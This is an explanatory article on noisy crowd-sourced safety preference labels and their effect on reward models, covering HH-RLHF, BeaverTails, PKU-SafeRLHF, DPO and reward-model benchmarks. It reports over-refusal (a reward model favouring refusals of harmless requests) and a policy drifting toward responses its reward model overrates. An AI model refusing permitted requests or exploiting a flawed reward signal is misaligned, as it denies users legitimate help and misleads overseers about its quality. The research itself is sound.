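# Label noise in crowd-sourced safety preference data and the effect of re-annotation on reward models

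## From a crowdworker's choice to a safety reward model

Safety preference data record which of two language model responses a person judged less harmful. Developers use these data late in training, when a model can already write fluently but may still help with a burglary if asked. They collect many thousands of comparisons and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will pick. They then train the language model, called the policy, towards responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Here, a safety reward model is one that scores how harmless a response is. It learns what counts as harmful mostly from its labels, which in the best-known public dataset came from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online.

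### Collecting one pair

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, created that dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the comparisons were collected. A worker chats with a language model and tries to get something harmful out of it, such as toxic language or help planning a bank robbery, a practice called red-teaming. After each message, the worker sees two responses and picks the more harmful one, and the chat continues from that response. One conversation typically yields about four comparisons.

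The interface also lets the worker say how strong the preference is. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so the data contain no ties. Each remaining comparison becomes a preference pair, which consists of a prompt (the conversation so far), two responses, and a single bit recording which response the worker picked. For harmlessness training the bit is flipped, so that the response the worker picked as more harmful becomes the rejected one and the other becomes the chosen one. "Chosen" therefore means only "less harmful than the alternative", as Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) stress in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, their outside audit of the data.

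Bai and colleagues gave the workers no definition of harm and let them use their own intuitions, in the hope that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. They chose which workers to keep based on the quality of their writing, not their labels. When the team looked for its most prolific workers, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data, so one person's idea of what counts as harmful could affect thousands of labels.

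### The Bradley-Terry model and the loss

A reward model is usually a copy of a language model whose last layer engineers have replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of a next word. The data contain no such numbers, only choices. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r and assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

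P(chosen preferred to rejected) = e^r_chosen / (e^r_chosen + e^r_rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

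If the network scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the difference is 1, the probability is σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 (natural logarithm). If it scores both the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If the two scores are swapped, the loss is 1.313, and training pushes them towards agreement with the label, whether or not the label is right.

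The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change the result. A score of 1.2 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt, and does not by itself show that a response is safe.

The formula also allows for disagreement, since a probability of 0.731 predicts that about 27 of 100 choices will go the other way. Bai and colleagues checked such predictions by sorting held-out pairs by score difference and counting how often people had preferred the higher-scored response. Their reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve 1/(1 + e^−Δ) very closely, where Δ is the score difference. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, as they were right a little more often than their scores implied.

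### From scores to a policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm (often proximal policy optimization) changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, write the goal as maximising the average of r(x, y) − λ log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)], where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_start the policy before this stage. The second term is a penalty, scaled by λ, for drifting away from the starting model. It is needed because a policy that trains for long enough starts producing responses that the reward model overrates. Bai and colleagues showed this by splitting their data in half, training a reward model on each half, and then training a policy against one reward model while also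 scoring it with the other. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used to train the policy kept giving higher scores than the other one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model, which could otherwise smooth over a bad label before it reaches the policy. It relies on the fact that a policy already implies a reward, which *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) gives as r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x), where π_ref is a frozen reference model, β is a constant and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference goes into the Bradley-Terry loss, and training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, each measured against the reference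 model. Chehbouni and colleagues used β = 0.1 when they trained small models on the Anthropic data with DPO. At that setting, an implied reward difference of 1, the same as in the example above, requires the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one to grow by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. Small shifts in the probability of each word can produce a change this large, because the probability of a response is a product over all its words.

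### The three datasets

Most of the controlled work on noisy safety labels uses one of three public datasets. Anthropic's is called HH-RLHF, with HH for "helpful and harmless". *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, repeats that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels were collected separately, and that only the harmless part contains harmlessness labels. The harmless part has about 42,000 training pairs, just over a quarter of the training set. Nearly all of it comes from the first phase of collection, when the only model available was an early one with 52 billion parameters, trained to behave as if prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. Workers collected about 2,000 more red-teaming comparisons with a better system in the second phase and none in the third. The responses in the harmless part therefore come from an assistant that is weak by present standards. Researchers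 kept using the dataset anyway. When Chehbouni and colleagues audited it, they counted over 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on it.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, draws its opening questions mainly from an Anthropic collection of red-teaming attempts. The team had a small model, Alpaca-7B, answer each question several times, and hired over 70 college-educated annotators. The annotators first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it raised no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, with the rule that a safe answer always ranks above an unsafe one. The full release has 333,963 safe-or-unsafe labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, an average of 3.34 labels per pair, and 361,903 comparisons for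 each of the two rankings. In a smaller first release of about 30,000 pairs, only one person labelled each pair.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, provides 265,000 question-answer pairs on 44,600 prompts, now with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, and 166,800 preference records. Some of these records are "dual", with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Others are "single", with one overall verdict in which the annotator has already traded the two off, so they are not harmlessness labels in the sense used here. Language models wrote most of the prompts. People and an AI system labelled the data jointly, which the group credits with making the labels more consistent. Consistency is an advantage for training, but consistent labels can still be wrong, because an AI labeller can repeat the same error.

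Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, and the safe-or-unsafe labels help supply one. Ji, Hong and colleagues trained a "cost model", in which a higher score means more harm, and added terms to its loss that push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. When they then asked people to grade responses for safety, a cost of zero fell about where the graders drew the line between safe and unsafe. HH-RLHF has no such labels, so a network trained on it can learn which of two responses is worse but not whether either is acceptable.

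### Measuring a reward model

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%. A pair counts as correct whether the chosen response scores higher by 0.01 or by 5, so accuracy doesn't measure the model's confidence.

A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on who labelled the test pairs. If the test pairs come from the same crowd as the training pairs, their labels contain the same kinds of error, and the model's correct choice is counted as wrong wherever the worker chose wrongly. Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling on such test sets, including HH-RLHF, at 60 to 70%, and attribute it to disagreement among annotators. Their benchmark, RewardBench, therefore uses pairs checked by hand. Its safety section has 740 pairs in five subsets. The table gives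 the size of each subset and the accuracy of three reward models on it, in per cent, from their 2024 results.

| Subset | Items | What should win | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | UltraRM-13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 136 | Refusal | 79.4 | 90.4 | 37.5 |
| Refusals Dangerous | 100 | Refusal | 93.0 | 93.0 | 18.0 |
| Refusals Offensive | 100 | Refusal | 97.0 | 83.0 | 21.0 |
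| XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | Refusal | 100.0 | 80.5 | 66.2 |
| XSTest Should Respond | 250 | Answer | 87.2 | 41.6 | 94.8 |

The last row penalises over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Its prompts contain alarming words but are harmless. *RM-Bench* (2024), another benchmark that borrows the same source, gives the example of asking how to kill an enemy in a video game. A reward model that always prefers the refusal gets 490 of the 740 items right, or 66%, but would get a perfect safety score without this subset. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat leans towards always preferring the refusal, and UltraRM-13b towards always preferring the answer. A single average would hide this difference, so anyone claiming that new labels made a reward model "safer" should report the last row separately.

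*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts, 450 of them on safety. The reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models score 20 or more points lower on it overall than on the original, but most of the extra difficulty is outside the safety part, on which the best models in the 2025 results already scored almost 97%. Both benchmarks are in use in 2026, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, reports results on both.

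Neither score guarantees a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues report that scores on their own benchmark match results much better, at least when the reward model picks the best of several finished responses. They warn that in reinforcement learning, a high-scoring reward model can still do badly if it comes from a different model family than the policy.

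### Three things that all get called noise

When researchers write that preference labels are noisy, they may mean quite different things.

The simplest kind of label noise is an accidental mistake. A worker means to mark the response with bomb-making instructions but clicks on the other one, or skims a long answer and misses the harmful paragraph at the end. Given another minute, the same worker would change the label. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, simulate such mistakes by swapping the chosen and rejected responses with a fixed probability, regardless of their content. Because these errors are random, more data can outweigh them.

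A careful worker can also answer the wrong question. If the developer wants to know which response could do more damage, but the worker marks whichever is ruder, a polite guide to shoplifting will always beat a curt refusal. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a case of this kind in RewardBench 2. The prompt asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The response marked as correct refuses on copyright grounds, while one marked as wrong sketches some fan fiction. The paper calls the label a mistake because a fan-fiction script is not a safety concern. Someone who thinks that copyright belongs under safety would have given that label deliberately, and would give it again on the next such prompt. Because this noise is systematic, collecting more labels from the same people only repeats it.

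Labels can also differ because of real differences of opinion. Two people can agree on the question, read both responses carefully and still prefer different ones. The same audit classifies a RewardBench 2 item about a copycat Big Mac sauce recipe as subjective because both responses are reasonable. No single label is correct for such a pair, so the data should record how people split. If 60 people in 100 prefer one response, the Bradley-Terry model should learn a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and the 40 dissenting labels help keep the difference that small.

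Label noise in the strict sense is the difference between the recorded labels and those that people would give if they applied the stated criterion carefully. It includes slips and labels given under another criterion, but not differences of opinion. This distinction is hard to draw in HH-RLHF because the stated criterion was only "more harmful", and each worker decided what that meant. Bai and colleagues compared labels on about 320 test examples and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The other 37% could be any mixture of slips, different criteria and differences of opinion, which can't be separated using a single binary choice per pair.

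## How the comparison task itself produces bad labels

Some of the disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers comes from the task itself. A careful worker who follows the instructions exactly can still produce a label that misleads a reward model, because the instructions omit something important or because neither response deserves to be preferred.

### No definition of harm

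Anthropic gave its red-teaming workers no definition of harm, so each worker had to decide what it meant. To see how they interpreted it, Chehbouni and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the workers' prompts into ten groups by similarity. Nine groups cover expected red-teaming topics, such as theft, drugs, privacy and racist language. The researchers named the tenth "irrelevant" because its prompts were unlikely to provoke a harmful answer from any model. For example, one worker asked what noises dinosaurs made, and another asked the assistant what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

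Suppose the assistant answers the dinosaur question with "they roared" in one response and "they probably hissed" in the other. Neither is harmful, but the worker still has to mark one as worse, and may choose based on accuracy, tone, or which response is on the left. HH-RLHF records this label in the same way as a label on two answers about burglary. It has no field for severity, so the two pairs count equally in training.

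Bai and colleagues did not define "harmless" because they wanted to test a training method rather than prescribe what the word means. Without a definition, nobody can properly check the labels afterwards.

### Two harmful responses and no way out

The worker also has to pick a winner when both responses are bad. Say a user asks how to leave a restaurant without paying. One response suggests slipping out while the staff are busy, and the other suggests ordering the most expensive wine before doing the same. The worker correctly marks the second as more harmful, so the first enters the harmlessness data as the chosen response, even though it is also advice on cheating a restaurant.

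Anthropic's procedure encouraged such pairs. Each red-teaming chat continued from the more harmful response, so these conversations tended to get worse with every turn, while conversations in the helpfulness task tended to get better. Once an assistant has gone along with a crime for two or three turns, there is a fair chance that neither of its next two responses is a refusal. Bai and colleagues wanted workers to be able to trick the model completely, which suited their other research on harmful behaviour, but they conceded that the choice was "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". They advised other teams to let users steer the conversation towards the better response instead.

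### What the winning responses look like

Chehbouni and colleagues read the chosen responses to find out what the workers' choices had left in the data. They first developed a set of categories from 400 conversations, then hand-sorted a random 10% of the roughly 42,000 chosen conversations in the harmless part, about 4,200. They looked only at what the assistant had done with the request, without questioning the workers' ideas of what was harmful.

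| Category | Share | What the chosen response does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful and gives advice | A user calls old people a burden, and the assistant replies that this is unfair and offers to talk about it |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Fails to answer: nonsense, a repeated question, a request for more information | A user asks for a list of perverse words, and the assistant prints a placeholder where a word should be |
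| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request, or gives a harmful opinion about a minority group | A user wants to pay a worker off the books, and the assistant goes along and suggests something far worse |

Fewer than one in eight of the winning responses were the kind of response that a developer would want to train on.

The largest group of preferred responses were broken ones, such as a placeholder, a row of punctuation marks or a confused "what do you mean?" These can't hurt anyone, so a worker asked to find the more harmful response will always, and correctly, choose the rude or dangerous one instead. But the reward model receives only the text and the label, which don't show whether the assistant declined the request or failed to understand it. In the sample, broken responses outnumber acceptable ones by nearly four to one. A reward model could do well on these pairs by giving high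 scores to responses that show confusion, and small models that the auditors trained on the data did start to apologise for not understanding.

Chehbouni and colleagues judged each chosen response by itself, so their 43.7% is not the share of wrong labels. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the less harmful response was rejected, so measuring it requires comparing both responses. In the restaurant pair, the chosen response belongs in the "harmful" category, yet the pair is labeled correctly. If the rejected response had been a polite refusal, the chosen one would still belong in that category, but the label would be wrong.

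The auditors write that workers chose these responses only because the alternative was worse. That is plausible for most of them, but the category counts don't show whether it is true. A label can also be wrong when the chosen response was acceptable, if the rejected response handled the request even more safely. The 43.7% figure is the share of chosen responses that were bad in absolute terms, so it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the flip rate.

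The count is itself noisy, because one team member read each conversation once. As a check, the team annotated 400 conversations again and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With category shares like these, two people labelling at random would match on about 39% of conversations, so a kappa of 0.50 means that the two readings matched on roughly 70%. In one conversation, the assistant wished that the Black Lives Matter movement would be less confrontational, which one annotator called harmful and another found acceptable. The overall shares are more reliable than the label on any single conversation, because they hardly changed between readings. One reading had 184 unhelpful conversations and 162 harmful ones, and the other had 183 and 170. The second set of published counts adds up to 413 for 400 conversations, however, so at least one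 of those counts is wrong.

The team also trained a small classifier on its annotations and ran it over the whole harmless part. The resulting shares were similar to those from the manual count, but the classifier was right on only 52% of the acceptable conversations in a held-out sample, so its results add little.

Comparison data can be better than HH-RLHF. Chehbouni and colleagues annotated the 58 harmlessness examples in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, and found 62% acceptable, 26% unhelpful and 12% harmful. This set was made more carefully than HH-RLHF, but it is too small to show much about what quality is achievable with tens of thousands of examples.

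### When people read a relative label as an absolute one

A pair of harmful responses is legitimate training data for a reward model, since it is true and possibly useful that one is worse than the other. The data becomes misleading when someone discards the rejected response and treats the chosen one as an example of a good answer.

This happens in the usual DPO recipe, which Chehbouni and colleagues followed in their own experiments. Engineers first fine-tune the policy to imitate only the chosen responses, and then train it on the pairs. On the harmless part of HH-RLHF, the first step trains the policy to imitate responses of which the auditors counted 43.7% as harmful and 44.5% as failures to answer. The restaurant label correctly identified the less harmful response, but it becomes an error when somebody uses it to judge whether that response is acceptable.

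Workers often had no good answer to choose, yet a response labeled "chosen" in a subset called "harmless" sounds like something a person approved of. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an illusion of choice.

Unacceptable chosen responses also harm reward models, though less directly. If only 11.8% of the chosen responses in HH-RLHF are acceptable, then at most 11.8% of the pairs can show a good response beating a bad one. A deployed safety reward model needs that contrast, because the choice for a current policy is usually between a competent refusal and a competent harmful answer. Most HH-RLHF pairs instead train the reward model to distinguish a bad response from a worse or broken one.

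The remedy is to record an absolute label as well, like the safe-or-unsafe labels in BeaverTails. Chehbouni and colleagues report that 45% of the preferred responses in BeaverTails are harmful according to those labels. The dataset's ranking rule lets an unsafe response win only against another unsafe one, so forced choices are common there too. BeaverTails users can find these pairs with one line of code and decide what to do with them, whereas HH-RLHF users would have to read the responses to find them.

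### Responses too alike to rank

Some pairs give annotators no basis for choosing. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF often mean the same thing. In one example they print, the two conversations differ only in the last reply, and both replies are toxic. A milder case would be two replies to a request for an insult, "you walnut" and "you turnip".

Anthropic's rule of discarding the weakest preferences was a partial safeguard, because a worker who saw no real difference between two responses could say so and have the pair excluded. But if a worker always gave a medium preference, the pairs they couldn't tell apart would have stayed in the data.

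When two responses are equally bad, a worker's choice between them is close to random, but the dataset records only that choice, and training pushes the scores apart based on whatever small difference the network can find. Random choices cancel out over many pairs, but consistent habits don't. If workers tended to mark the longer of two equally bad responses as more harmful, the reward model would learn to score shorter responses as safer.

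A related problem will grow as models improve. Bai and colleagues found that, on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, their reward models became less accurate as they raised the threshold. They suggest that this happens because good responses are harder to tell apart, are rarer in the training data, and usually have similar scores. They could not separate these effects.

### Merging labels that answer different questions

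Developers seldom use harmlessness labels alone. Bai and colleagues combined theirs with helpfulness labels, but workers picked the worse response in the harmlessness task and the better one in the helpfulness task. The two interfaces were nearly identical apart from the question, and Anthropic invited workers who found red-teaming upsetting to switch to the helpfulness task. A worker who switched but kept picking the worse response out of habit would have produced inverted labels.

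Labels that mark the more harmful reply are easy to flip before the helpfulness and harmlessness data are merged, but the two criteria are harder to reconcile. If a user asks how to open the lock on a garden shed, a helpfulness worker will prefer clear instructions, while a harmlessness worker may prefer a reply that doesn't help. The merged data labels both preferred replies "chosen", so a network trained on it has to infer from the conversation which standard applied.

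Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on labels from one standard did much worse than chance on labels from the other. Two unrelated standards would have given about 50% accuracy. A result far below that means the standards rank many pairs in opposite order, so a label that is correct under one is flipped under the other.

Mixing the two datasets worked better than this might suggest. Reward models trained on the mixture learned both standards, and larger models did better on both and were less sensitive to the proportions of the mix. *Constitutional AI* repeats the finding that the resulting policies were significantly more harmless than those trained on helpfulness alone, so the harmlessness labels carry a real signal, whatever their flaws. Still, Bai and colleagues thought that collecting the data in opposite directions, with helpful conversations getting better and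 red-teaming conversations getting worse, had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

Later researchers mostly forgot that caveat. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers that cite the Anthropic work and found that half of them describe the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness as a consequence of making models safe, whatever the data. Some of the tension is real, since no response can both explain how to kill someone and refuse to. But refusing an innocent question because it mentions a religious group doesn't make a model safer, and the auditors are right to suspect the data in such cases.

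For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness and, for comparison, by a single blend of the two. They then trained one policy on each kind of label and had GPT-4 compare each policy with the starting model. The policy trained on separate labels won 82.57% of the harmlessness comparisons, and the one trained on blended labels won 68.64%. The training algorithms also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone. The researchers' explanation is that blending two preferences into one verdict makes the annotator's task ambiguous.

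### BeaverTails: first the safety label, then the ranking

For the first two weeks of BeaverTails, annotators judged whether each question-answer pair was safe and then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, all in one pass. Ji and colleagues report that under this design, annotators and researchers could not agree on what a harmless answer to a harmful question looks like. They argued over whether a factual error makes an answer harmful, and over how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control or the legalisation of marijuana.

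These arguments ruined much of the ranking data. The order of the answers depended on the safety verdicts, so one wrong verdict could spoil the whole ranking. If an annotator mistook a balanced answer about gun control for political agitation, that answer would rank below a bland one, and the researchers could not use the comparison.

The team then split the task into the two stages of the final procedure. Annotators first checked each answer against the 14 harm categories, which replaced one vague judgement with a series of yes-or-no questions. They then ranked answers that already had safety labels. The written guidelines also resolved the earlier disagreements. A factual error counts as unsafe only if it concerns personal safety, law or morality. For example, annotators are to mark an answer as safe if it confuses the events of 6 January 2021 in the United States with an election in Ukraine.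 An answer that says drink-driving is illegal "but please drive slowly when you do" is unsafe. On controversial subjects, a safe answer presents both sides.

The guidelines also count an empty response, such as a flat refusal, as safe, but they count a safe answer that adds advice, facts or legal grounds as safer, and annotators should rank it higher. This keeps broken responses from winning easily, as they did in HH-RLHF. It also makes the harmlessness ranking depend partly on usefulness, so the two standards are not quite as separate as the dataset's description suggests.

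The researchers checked at least 10% of the data in each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. They rejected every batch in the first two weeks, but over two months agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Ji and colleagues attribute a gain of about 15% to the two-stage design and call it a significant factor in the overall rise. Other factors also helped. The researchers discussed the annotators' questions almost daily, the annotation company asked for several urgent face-to-face meetings, and everyone was getting more practice. The 15% figure is the team's estimate, because no second group stayed on the old task for comparison.

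These figures also measure agreement between annotators and researchers, on batches that the company's inspectors had already reviewed. In the full release, annotators agreed with each other 81.68% of the time on the safety label but only 60.91% of the time on the harmlessness ranking. When both answers are unsafe, annotators still have to decide which is worse, and splitting the task doesn't make that easier.

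Splitting the task means that errors in the first stage affect the second. A safe answer mislabelled as unsafe has to rank below every safe one, however careful the annotator. Annotators could therefore flag a label they thought was wrong and rank by their own judgement. The research team then re-examined every comparison that involved the flagged answer.

### PKU-SafeRLHF: an AI adviser and degrees of harm

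For PKU-SafeRLHF, the same group kept the two stages and tried to remove bad pairs before annotators ranked them. Ji and colleagues generated one response to each prompt, then ten candidates for the second response. They kept the three candidates least similar to the first response, removed garbled text and chose at random from the rest. They report 32% less garbled or unclear content than in BeaverTails. Annotators could also withdraw a pair, whereas HH-RLHF workers would have had to pick a response. The guidelines' grounds for withdrawal include prompts that lack context, questions beyond the annotator's knowledge, and nearly identical responses, such as "apple" with and without a full stop.

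The team had learned from BeaverTails that annotators remained inconsistent even after extensive training, so it had GPT-4 first examine each question-answer pair, suggest labels, and write an analysis. One of 28 annotators then chose the labels with this advice on the screen. In the second stage, annotators compared two responses for harmlessness and for helpfulness, with the safety labels and further comments from GPT-4 in view.

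Each unsafe question-answer pair also received one of three severity levels, based on who is affected and what it would take to remedy the harm. The last column shows how the guidelines apply these levels to breaches of privacy.

| Level | Impact | What it takes to respond | Privacy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or a small, local effect | Simple personal measures | Accidentally giving away a friend's contact details |
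| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly illegal | Government or professional intervention | Disclosing someone's health records without permission |
| Severe | Serious, far-reaching damage to whole groups | National or international resources | Leaking millions of sensitive records |

Severity labels provide information that HH-RLHF lacks. Users can give more weight to severe cases, or compare an insult with a fraud on a common scale. But the levels are coarse and don't replace the ranking. In one example from a dataset with these labels, both answers to a question about stealing classified information recommend deceptive emails, and both are labeled "severe", yet the annotators still ranked one as less harmful. Because the dataset includes both the ranking and the severity labels, users can see that the preferred answer is still unsafe.

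Minor harm seems to be the hardest severity level to identify. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on the severity labels identified 85% of the moderate cases and 64% of the severe ones but only 47% of the minor ones. Either annotators drew the line between harmless and slightly harmful inconsistently, or the classifier had too few minor cases to learn from.

The group measured pairwise agreement among GPT-4, the crowdworkers, the quality control team, the project manager and the researchers. Agreement ranged from 82.3%, between GPT-4 and the crowdworkers, to 88.2%, between the project manager and the researchers. The group presents its joint procedure as more consistent than that of BeaverTails, but these numbers only partly support the claim. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed 83.8% of the time, less than the 88–92% that BeaverTails reached by the end. The new task was harder,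 with 19 categories and three levels of severity, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The new figures also can't be compared with the 60.91% from BeaverTails, which covers only harmlessness rankings.

The crowdworkers had also seen GPT-4's suggestion before they answered, so their agreement with it is not an independent check. They clearly didn't just copy it, since they disagreed with it in more than one case in six. But GPT-4 also did the first inspection, which checked 20% of the labelled data and sent back any batch in which fewer than 80% of the labels passed. Human inspectors then sampled 10% of what got through, and researchers another 5 to 10%, each with a threshold of 85%. If GPT-4 misjudged a certain kind of answer and the annotator followed its suggestion, the first inspection would pass the label, and only these smaller human samples could catch the mistake.

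## Annotators who contradict themselves and annotators who disagree

Better instructions don't remove every bad label, because some of the problems come from the annotators. An annotator may score the same reply differently on two days, and then at least one score is a poor measure of what that person thinks. Two annotators may also each score replies consistently for months and never agree with each other.

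### The same person, asked twice

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no opinion and were being polite. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in preference data in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

They needed people who had rated the same thing, or nearly the same thing, more than once. The widely used RLHF datasets rarely include such repeated ratings, so they used PRISM and PluriHarms instead. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible), assuming that an assistant answered helpfully. Most of the prompts are borderline by design.

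In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 cases to the person having no opinion and 14 to opinions made up on the spot. In one of those 14, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like carelessness, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. These are the researchers' interpretations, and since they examined only inconsistent cases, the counts don't show how common each kind is among all ratings.

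PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared each person's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%). That figure overstates how often annotators contradict themselves, because the researchers say four of the seven pairs are not equivalent. One pair contains a question about how a school records grades and a question about which personal details it keeps. People rated the second 23 points more harmful on average, which is a reasonable response to the difference between the questions.

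On the three equivalent pairs, which are a fairer test, 71% of the comparisons were within 15 points and 17% were more than 30 points apart. In the worst case, one person scored a request to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. The group's average also differed by 15 points between the two wordings, so asking more people would not have removed the effect of wording.

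### The inconsistency ratio

Three pairs are too few to grade individual annotators, so Ghafouri and colleagues devised a measure that uses more of each person's ratings. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they then calculated

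inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random groups of that person's ratings

Each random group contains as many ratings as the theme. Dividing by the variance of these groups corrects for differences in how much of the scale people use. A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings picked at random, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most people's average ratio was below 1.

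The ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with a person's mean harm rating, and people below the median ratio rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful than people above it did. The annotators who count as inconsistent on this measure therefore also tended to be more permissive.

If the low-ratio half is right about harm, the other half adds systematic noise. Suppose the low-ratio half rates a prompt 57 on average and the high-ratio half rates it 44. The average across a large crowd will be about 50.5, and adding a thousand more raters from the same population will not change that.

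According to the paper's abstract, filtering out the high-inconsistency annotators moves mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Both figures look too high for the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the gap between the mean ratings of the two halves of the annotators. The overall mean lies about midway between them, so dropping one half should move it by only 6 or 7 points.

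The flips come from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority verdict, with 50 as the line between harmful and not. Compared with draws from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the low-ratio half, and on 11 when they drew only from the high-ratio half. Adding the two counts gives 18.7%, close to the published 18.6%, but the paper doesn't explain how that figure was calculated. Removing the inconsistent annotators therefore seems to flip about one verdict in nine, rather than the nearly one in five given in the paper. The researchers also report no comparison with a randomly chosen half, which might flip a few verdicts too.

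Developers apparently can't use a questionnaire to spot such annotators in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the ratio from race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of online toxicity and psychological traits, but these explained almost nothing. In their model of 97 annotators, the ratio also varied more than four times as much between harm themes as between people (variances of 0.036 and 0.008), which is odd for a measure meant to identify unreliable individuals.

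### Contradictory or merely permissive?

The −0.65 has another possible interpretation. Each harm theme contains both mild and severe prompts, and an annotator who tells them apart will give them different scores. For example, two hypothetical annotators, Ana and Ben, might each rate five requests about privacy and five about weapons, with each set ranging from innocent to alarming.

| | Privacy requests | Weapons requests | Mean rating | Inconsistency ratio |
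|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Ben | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40 | about 1.1 |

Ana rates by topic, so she gives a question about the history of the crossbow the same 80 as a request for a bomb. Ben rates by severity and never contradicts himself, but he has the higher ratio and the lower mean, so the filter would remove him and keep Ana. The upper limit of the scale also favors annotators like Ana, since someone who rates every prompt about children 90 or more has little room to vary within that theme.

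Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether inattention explains their results. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that these inconsistencies vary with wording and content. This reasonably answers the concern about carelessness, but it doesn't address Ben's case.

Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people gave somewhat lower harm ratings in the same data, so a filter that removes permissive people might be expected to remove them disproportionately, but it did not noticeably do so. However, all the traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, and an effect that weak could easily go undetected among 97 people, so this finding doesn't settle the matter either.

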